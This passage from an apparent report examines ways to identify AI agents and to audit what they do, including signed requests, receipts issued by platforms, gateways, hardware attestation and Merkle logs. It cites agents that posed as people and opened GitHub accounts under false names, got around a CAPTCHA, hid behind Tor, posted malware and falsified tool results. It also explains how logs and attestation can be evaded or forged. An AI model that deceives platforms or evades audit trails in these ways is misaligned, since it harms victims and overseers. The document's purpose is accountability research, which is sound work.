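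NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's identity specialists, describes password sharing as a common way to give agents access. It also warns about agents that run under a user's local account, because they can do whatever the user can and appear in the records as the user. In an example of the harm from South and colleagues, a physician's text-only agent logs in to a medical portal as the physician, and the portal opens every record to it, including a video the agent can't process. The portal's log would then suggest that the physician had seen the whole file.

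One remedy is to tie each token to a private key, so that a copied token is useless without the key. This works well against a thief on another machine but does little about a sub-agent on the same machine that can also read the key.

According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, no widely deployed token can prove a whole chain of delegation. OAuth is designed for cases where a person is present to approve access and only one program receives it, but agents often act hours after that approval and across several services. Developers therefore tend to let the agent reuse the user's token or give it a permanent key with broad access.

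Signed requests don't fill this gap. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, Alice's agent uses another company's remote browser, and the agent and the browser both sign the request. The signatures show that the browser passed on a request signed by the agent, but they don't show that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

Chan and colleagues point out that a user can also avoid the links by copying the text of one instance into a new one by hand. The new ID would then have no connection to the old one.

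### An agent that poses as a person

None of this would have identified the agent that attacked myNetwork in AISI's tests. It opened ordinary GitHub accounts under invented names, and an agent trying to pass as a person will not present an identifier. Meunier and Major design for honest clients that willingly identify themselves to websites. The working group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, excludes techniques for distinguishing people from bots that don't participate.

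An operator can avoid relying on the agent's honesty by routing all outgoing traffic through a gateway that adds the signatures, and keeping the private key where the agent can't reach it. AISI's agent used Tor, whose encryption would have prevented a gateway from signing the requests inside, so the operator would also have to block any connection that the gateway can't read. These measures would help with careless operators, but not with a criminal who wants the agent to stay hidden.

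Supporters of identifiers reply that platforms can treat unidentified automation differently. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how many requests a visitor can make without an ID, or demanding an ID from visitors who fail a CAPTCHA. Agents with an ID could skip the CAPTCHA. GitHub, for example, might make a new account that behaves like software but has no ID wait a week before opening pull requests on strangers' repositories. Honest agents would have a reason to identify themselves, and moderators would have fewer suspicious accounts to examine.

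#### False matches

This reply depends on the platform recognising unlabelled automation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform gets a million new accounts, 10,000 of them run by undisclosed agents. Its test catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the people. It therefore flags 9,000 agents and 19,800 people, so more than two thirds of the flagged accounts belong to people. Delaying these people's pull requests may be acceptable, but banning their accounts would not be.

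A missing signature can't help much in distinguishing bots from people while most of both send unsigned requests. Meunier and Major state that an unsigned request provides a website with no information about its sender.

Identifiers can also lead to false accusations. If someone steals Harbor Tools' key and uses it for an attack, the evidence will point to Harbor Tools. Chan and colleagues warn that innocent users may lack the expertise to challenge an ID system, and advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

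#### Anonymity

A website that can identify every bot can also discriminate against bots it dislikes, such as one that compares prices. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this. An organisation called an anchor checks that a bot's operator meets certain conditions, such as being a registered company, and issues a credential. The bot then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that its credential is valid without revealing which bot it is. The website can still limit how often each bot visits.

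This protects privacy but makes reconstruction harder. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a website can't use their system to audit a bot's behaviour, block a particular bot or link its visits. The anchor can't match a proof to the credential it issued either. Even with court orders against the website and the anchor, an investigator would learn nothing more from the system about who had sent a request, and would have to rely on IP addresses.

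Different rules for different actions would ease the conflict. Anonymous credentials are enough for reading public pages, where a website mostly needs to limit the load. When an agent opens accounts, posts or contacts people, being able to identify its operator justifies the loss of anonymity. Chan and colleagues also think IDs are most justified when an AI system moves money or contacts people, but they would still let systems without IDs use services.

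A key can identify an agent's operator without identifying the user. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individual people. The key would identify Harbor Tools, and an investigator would need Harbor Tools' cooperation or a legal order to learn about Maria.

#### Small operators

*Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) records a concern that bots might have to authenticate everywhere, which would make it harder to introduce new ones and favour large companies. A student with a web domain can publish a key, so the technology is a small barrier. The greater danger is that large websites will accept only keys from companies they already know.

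Signatures could also help small operators because they don't depend on an IP address. Many websites judge a bot by its address, so an operator that rents cloud machines may lose its reputation when the address changes, or inherit a bad one from an earlier customer. For people who run agents on their own computers, Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues security certificates for websites.

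### Proving personhood

Platforms could also ask users to prove that they are human. Under one proposal, an issuer gives a credential to an applicant after checking that they are a real person who has not already received one. The person can then prove to a website that they hold a credential without revealing their name. South and colleagues would combine this with delegation, so that a website could admit both verified people and agents acting for them.

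If GitHub had required such a credential for each account, the agent in AISI's tests would have needed two, one for the account that posted the malware and one for the account that endorsed it. With no person helping, it would have had to steal them or trick people into lending them, which would have been much harder than getting around the CAPTCHA, as it did.

The credential would prove that a person had obtained it, but not that a person was using it, because the holder could lend it to an agent. If the credential also hides the holder's name, an investigator who finds that an agent has used it still can't identify the holder. Some people would also lose access to GitHub because they couldn't pass the issuer's check or didn't trust the issuer. That is a serious drawback for a site that anyone can now join with an email address.

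### Standards and adoption in 2026

Work on standards is behind schedule. The IETF working group planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026, but the draft by Meunier and Major became a working-group document only in September. The group also hasn't decided how much a website should learn about a bot. The agenda for its July meeting gave 40 minutes each to the signed and anonymous proposals (IETF, 2026). Another individual draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish details about themselves in a standard format.

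In February 2026, the US agency NIST used *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) to ask how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has published a summary of the responses, but its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as soliciting comments, with a draft project description yet to come.

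The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, set out the problems in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced two working drafts, one on actions that need prior approval and one on permission to use tools. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI* reports that existing frameworks can support agents that work within a single organisation. Supporting agents that work across organisations is harder, as is logging them.

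Some companies have started to use signed requests. According to *web-bot-auth* (2026), a blogger's guide, OpenAI signs requests from its browsing agent Operator, and Cloudflare, AWS and Vercel check signatures. There seems to be no public figure for the share of agent traffic that is signed. Rescorla and Barnes cite estimates that bots account for about 35% of Wikimedia's traffic and over half of Cloudflare's.

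GitHub's labels for its own coding agent, Copilot, are among the most complete in use. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each commit names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. The commit message also links to the session log, which shows the agent's reasoning and tool use. A commit therefore identifies the agent, the user and the instance, and GitHub is the operator. The announcement calls the link permanent but doesn't specify how long GitHub keeps the log.

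Anyone can type "Copilot" as a commit's author, so these labels were easy to imitate at first. The agent has signed every commit since April, and GitHub marks these commits as "Verified" (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026). The signature also protects the co-author's name and the link to the log.

Unsigned labels are less reliable. In 2026, Microsoft corrected a feature of its code editor, VS Code, that could list Copilot as co-author of changes made without AI. An investigator who finds an unsigned Copilot label should look for a session log before concluding that an agent wrote the code.

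## Attestation of agent activity

A signature on one of Copilot's commits shows who made the commit, but it reveals little about what else the agent did. Activity attestation covers the actions themselves. It is a signed statement that a particular system did or recorded a particular thing, and someone who doesn't trust the agent's operator can check it. Suppose Harbor Tools' agent pushes a commit to GitHub:

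| | Example | What an outsider can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A request signed with Harbor Tools' key | Harbor Tools' key signed the request |
| Logging | Harbor Tools' log entry for the push | Harbor Tools' word |
| Attestation | GitHub's signed statement that the account pushed commit 9c41e07 at 14:05:17 | GitHub's word, even if Harbor Tools is lying |

The outsider still has to trust GitHub, but GitHub has less reason than Harbor Tools to lie about the push.

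*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It starts from a list of the kinds of action that need accounting for, such as tool calls and messages. The record must cover every action of these kinds, which is the hardest requirement to meet. For each action, it must bind together which agent acted, the action's inputs and outputs, and its place in the session. Nobody, including the operator, should be able to deny or change any of these later without a checker noticing.

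In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. They also added a hash chain to one framework, aider, and made it write false records of 28 runs. The chain still passed verification every time.

### A receipt from the platform

One solution is for the platform that receives an agent's request to sign a receipt for it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, describes a protocol for this called Sello. If Maria Silva's agent, which Harbor Tools runs, asks a platform to post a comment, Sello works like this:

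1. The agent presents a signed token that gives it permission to act for Maria. The token also contains a public key for encrypting messages to her.
2. The platform checks the token, then posts the comment or refuses.
3. The platform writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of what the agent sent and received.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only Maria can read it, signs it with its own private key and sends it to a public log.
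5. Maria later searches the log for receipts linked to her token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

Harbor Tools doesn't have the platform's signing key, so it can't forge a receipt. The agent can't replace Maria's encryption key with another, because that would invalidate the token's signature.

The cryptography requires little computing time or storage. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, a receipt was 467 bytes and took about 0.45 milliseconds to create, and checking 100,000 receipts would take about 32 seconds. These times exclude sending receipts to a real public log.

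Sello would have been less useful in the 2026 incidents because it is designed for owners who want to investigate their own agents. OpenAI and AISI were running agents for themselves, so only the organisation under investigation could have decrypted the receipts. Figuera suggests encrypting them so that a regulator could read them too, but nobody has built this. The agent that attacked myNetwork also had no token linking its GitHub accounts to AISI, so GitHub would not have known whose key to use.

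Like Sharif's log records, a receipt contains only hashes of the agent's request and the platform's reply, so investigators can use it to verify a copy of a deleted comment but not to recover the comment itself.

### A gateway that signs each request

An operator can start using a gateway without waiting for platforms to cooperate. The agent's requests then follow these steps:

1. The operator blocks every connection from the agent's machine except the one to the gateway.
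2. The agent asks the gateway to do something, such as send an email.
3. The gateway checks the request against the operator's rules and records its decision.
4. If the rules allow the request, the gateway forwards it and records the reply.
5. The gateway signs the records and regularly sends the latest hash to an outside party.

*Auditable Agents* reports tests of Aegis, a working system that checks tool calls before they run and keeps signed, hash-chained records of them. Aegis works with 14 agent frameworks. In the tests, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) proposes a similar system that signs a receipt for each outside call.

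The operator usually controls the signer, as with the gateway in Sharif's draft. Figuera found this in several products and proposals, including Pipelock and Attested Intelligence. Pipelock's developers list signing by an independent third party as a future feature. An outside company could run the gateway, but it would then see everything the agent sends, including passwords.

A gateway can also lose records by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested Oathpost, which saves each decision to disk before it tells the agent whether to proceed, and gives no permission if the save fails. Shaw ran it 70 times, usually with a deliberate fault such as a database crash, and sent it 155,946 requests. Every decision that Oathpost returned was in the record.

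Shaw then switched the database to a faster setting, which confirms a record as saved before it reaches the disk. Over five runs, crashes erased seven decisions that Oathpost had already returned, but every hash chain still passed verification. Sello would face a similar risk if a platform answered the agent first and sent the receipt to the log later, an option Figuera recommends for speed.

Saving first took about 45% of the server's time per decision when the system was lightly loaded. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's chain could handle about 58 decisions a second, enough for roughly 290 agents if each made one tool call every five seconds. A test with 1,200 agents, like OpenAI's, would need several chains or a faster machine.

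Even a complete record of decisions doesn't show which actions the agent took. In Shaw's tests, the client stopped waiting for a decision after two seconds, and 4,548 decisions arrived later than that. A signed entry that allows an email therefore doesn't prove that the agent sent it, though the recipient's mail server could provide that proof.

### A processor that vouches for its software

Hardware attestation is a way to check whether the operator has altered the software that writes the log. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* divides this work among three roles.

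| Role | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The machine that runs the agent's control program |
| Verifier | Checks that evidence against a policy | An independent testing laboratory |
| Relying party | Uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the machine | A regulator that has received the agent's transcript |

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, shows how to connect this process to an agent's log:

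1. As the machine starts, a security chip records a hash of each piece of software that loads.
2. The verifier sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs the software hashes together with the random number and a hash of the agent's latest log entry.
4. The verifier checks the signature, using the chip maker's statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It also compares the software hashes with those of the approved version.
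5. The verifier sends its result to the relying party.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an answer produced before it changed the software. Sokolov tested the process on a security chip simulated in software. The checks accepted a correct answer and rejected three others: one with a changed hash representing a different model, an old answer sent again, and a genuine answer paired with a forged log entry. The test shows that the steps work together, but it involved no real chip or AI model.

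A stronger version runs the control program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that encrypts the program's memory, so the machine's owner normally can't read or alter the program while it runs. However, *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that attestation proves which code the processor loaded, not that the code is correct.

Dai and colleagues ran the official version of an agent called SWE-agent 28 times with one model, and in 19 of the runs the agent's record left out tool calls that the model had made. An attested copy would have passed every hardware check and produced the same faulty records. Attestation also would not have exposed the tool results that OpenAI's agents falsified.

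Many operators also use a model that runs on another company's computers. Attesting the operator's machine would then cover the control program but not the model. The model's provider would have to attest its own machines too.

#### Speed and physical attacks

Slowdown is no longer a strong objection to TEEs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of language models on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Protection slowed well-configured systems by about 1% to 3%, although standard settings could slow them by 30% to 40%. Training was 10% to 13% slower. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor of this technology, and they did not measure how long attestation itself takes.

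Physical attacks are a more serious problem. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's memory and its processor and records the encrypted traffic. The processors they attacked always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. By matching repeated patterns, they recovered a key that Intel processors use for attestation. They could then sign false statements about what a machine was running, and they passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs with no protection.

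*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that one forged statement contained nonsensical software hashes and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. Intel and AMD both treat such attacks as outside the scope of their products' protections. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a second attack from 2025, Battering RAM, that exploits the same weakness, and says a fix requires hardware changes.

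An operator that keeps the machines in its own building could install such a device, so hardware attestation is much better evidence when an independent company houses the machines. Chuang and colleagues report that some TEE users now plan to accept only processors in places they know to be secure.

### Public logs and Merkle trees

Whoever holds a signed receipt can still delete it. Publishing receipts in an append-only log makes this harder, because outsiders can notice if the log's operator removes or changes an entry. These logs usually arrange their records in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left:

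```
                 root = H(h12, h34)
                /                  \
       h12 = H(h1, h2)       h34 = H(h3, h4)
         /        \            /        \
       h1          h2        h3          h4
       |           |         |           |
    record 1   record 2   record 3   record 4
```

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the log's operator supplies h4 and h12. The checker hashes record 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get a root. If it matches the root the operator signed, record 3 is in the log. The checker doesn't need to see the other records.

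The proof for four records takes two hashes, and each doubling of the number of records adds one more hash. A proof for n records therefore takes about log₂(n) hashes. For a million records, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a simple hash chain, the checker would have to recalculate every hash from the record in question to the end of the chain.

A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one. But a dishonest log operator could show one version to the investigator and another to everyone else. Outside witnesses make this difficult by checking that each new root extends the last one they saw before adding their own signatures to it. An investigator who requires signatures from several witnesses can be fairly sure that others see the same log.

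Witnesses don't check whether the records are true. Valsorda writes in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that these logs are useless unless someone monitors them. For example, if a platform publishes a false receipt under Maria's token, the log will preserve it, and Maria has to notice it.

Permanent records also create privacy problems, because nobody can remove a person's data from the log. Encryption helps, but each of Sello's receipts still shows which platform signed it and includes a label derived from the token, so anyone could count how often a particular agent used that platform.

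#### SCITT and existing logs

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes SCITT, a general design for such logs that the IETF has published as a proposed standard. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service, which checks that the statement meets its rules, adds it to the log and returns a receipt. This receipt proves only that the statement is in the log, whereas a Sello receipt is the platform's own account of what the agent did.

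SCITT's examples, such as a company's statement that it has tested a program, come from software supply chains. GitHub or a gateway could use the same design for statements about agents, but as of May 2026 Figuera had found no SCITT working-group draft that does this. IETF's *SCRAPI* (2026), which specifies how to submit statements and fetch receipts, was still a draft that month.

Public logs already work at a large scale elsewhere. Companies that issue security certificates for websites must submit each certificate to two independent logs. Valsorda's *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* puts the cost of running a log at about $10,000 a year, including hardware, but says there are too few independent operators. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes a log for software signatures that returns a proof as soon as someone uploads a record.

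### What a valid proof leaves out

A Merkle proof shows that a record is in the log, but not that the log contains every action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account.

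Zhao also proves that no analysis of the agent's log alone can solve this problem. An agent that sent only three emails in a month, all approved, could have the same log as one that also sent an unapproved email and left it out. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same conclusion in both cases, even though "every email had approval" is true only in the first. Signing the log or publishing its hashes doesn't help, because the signatures and hashes would also be the same.

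Disproving the firm's claim is easier. One genuine email without approval is enough, as long as the auditor has a complete list of approvals.

Public logs have the same limitation. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) points out that a log's rules can set a deadline for including a submitted record, but they don't determine which events someone should have submitted.

#### Comparing receipts with the operator's log

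An investigator can narrow the gap by comparing the platforms' receipts with the operator's log in both directions.

| Platform receipt | Operator's log entry | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The action happened, if the details match |
| Yes | No | The log is incomplete, or someone else used the account |
| No | Yes | The request never arrived, the receipt is missing, or the entry is false |
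| No | No | Nothing happened, or the agent used a route that neither record covers |

Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison. They kept a second record, outside the control program, of what passed between the program and the model, and altered copies of the program's own records. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Detection was lower in a separate test without the second record, where the best AI reader noticed about half of the alterations and groups of three people noticed 37%.

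Some receipts may still be missing. If Maria asks a public log for her receipts, it could return ten valid ones and withhold ten more. Figuera suggests sending receipts to several logs or downloading a whole log and searching it. Platforms could also number the receipts for each token and sign a monthly total. If Maria had numbers 1 to 19 and the platform's total was 20, she would know one was missing.

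None of this helps if the agent used a platform that the investigator doesn't know about. OpenAI's agents wrote to a wiki running software more than 20 years old, and such a site will probably never issue receipts. If an agent uses a stolen token, the receipt goes to the token's owner, which could at least warn them that someone else is using it.

The best defence is to force all of the agent's traffic through a gateway and have someone else, such as the cloud company, keep a network log. A connection that appears in the network log but not in the gateway's records suggests that the agent used an unknown route. But this works only for machines the investigator knows about. A network log at OpenAI might show connections to the Modal sandbox that its agents used against Hugging Face, but it would not show everything the agents did from there.

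### Who would pay for receipts

According to Figuera, no services were using Sello as of May 2026. The computation it requires is too small to explain this. A platform that handles a billion requests a day would need about 125 hours of processor time a day to create a receipt for each one, which five or six processor cores could supply.

Storage is a bigger expense. A billion receipts a day would take up about 467 gigabytes, more than Valsorda's entire certificate log held in June 2026. A platform could cut this sharply by issuing receipts only for actions that change something, such as posts and new accounts. It could also send the receipts directly to account holders and publish only the root of a Merkle tree every hour, adding less than a kilobyte of hashes a day to the public log.

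Platforms have other reasons to refuse to issue signed receipts. A receipt could become evidence against the platform, for example by proving that it accepted malware. The platform would also have to protect another signing key and answer questions from customers whose receipts didn't match their logs. The receipts would mostly help other people settle disputes.

Figuera suggests three ways to change this: a legal requirement, a link to payments, or higher prices for services that issue receipts. The EU's logging duties are a weak basis for a legal requirement because they don't cover an outside platform like GitHub. Payments look more promising, because the buyer and the seller both want proof of what an agent ordered, and the payment company could refuse to release the money without a receipt.

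Platforms sign some records when they benefit from doing so. GitHub, for example, already signs its notification emails. It could also sign the security logs that users can export, at fairly low cost, and business customers might pay for signed logs as part of their plan.

The people an agent harms would often benefit most from receipts, but they have no contract with the operator and may never have used the platform. They can't pay for receipts in advance because they don't know they will need them. A legal duty on large platforms to issue receipts for posts, uploads and new accounts would help them more than a paid service would.
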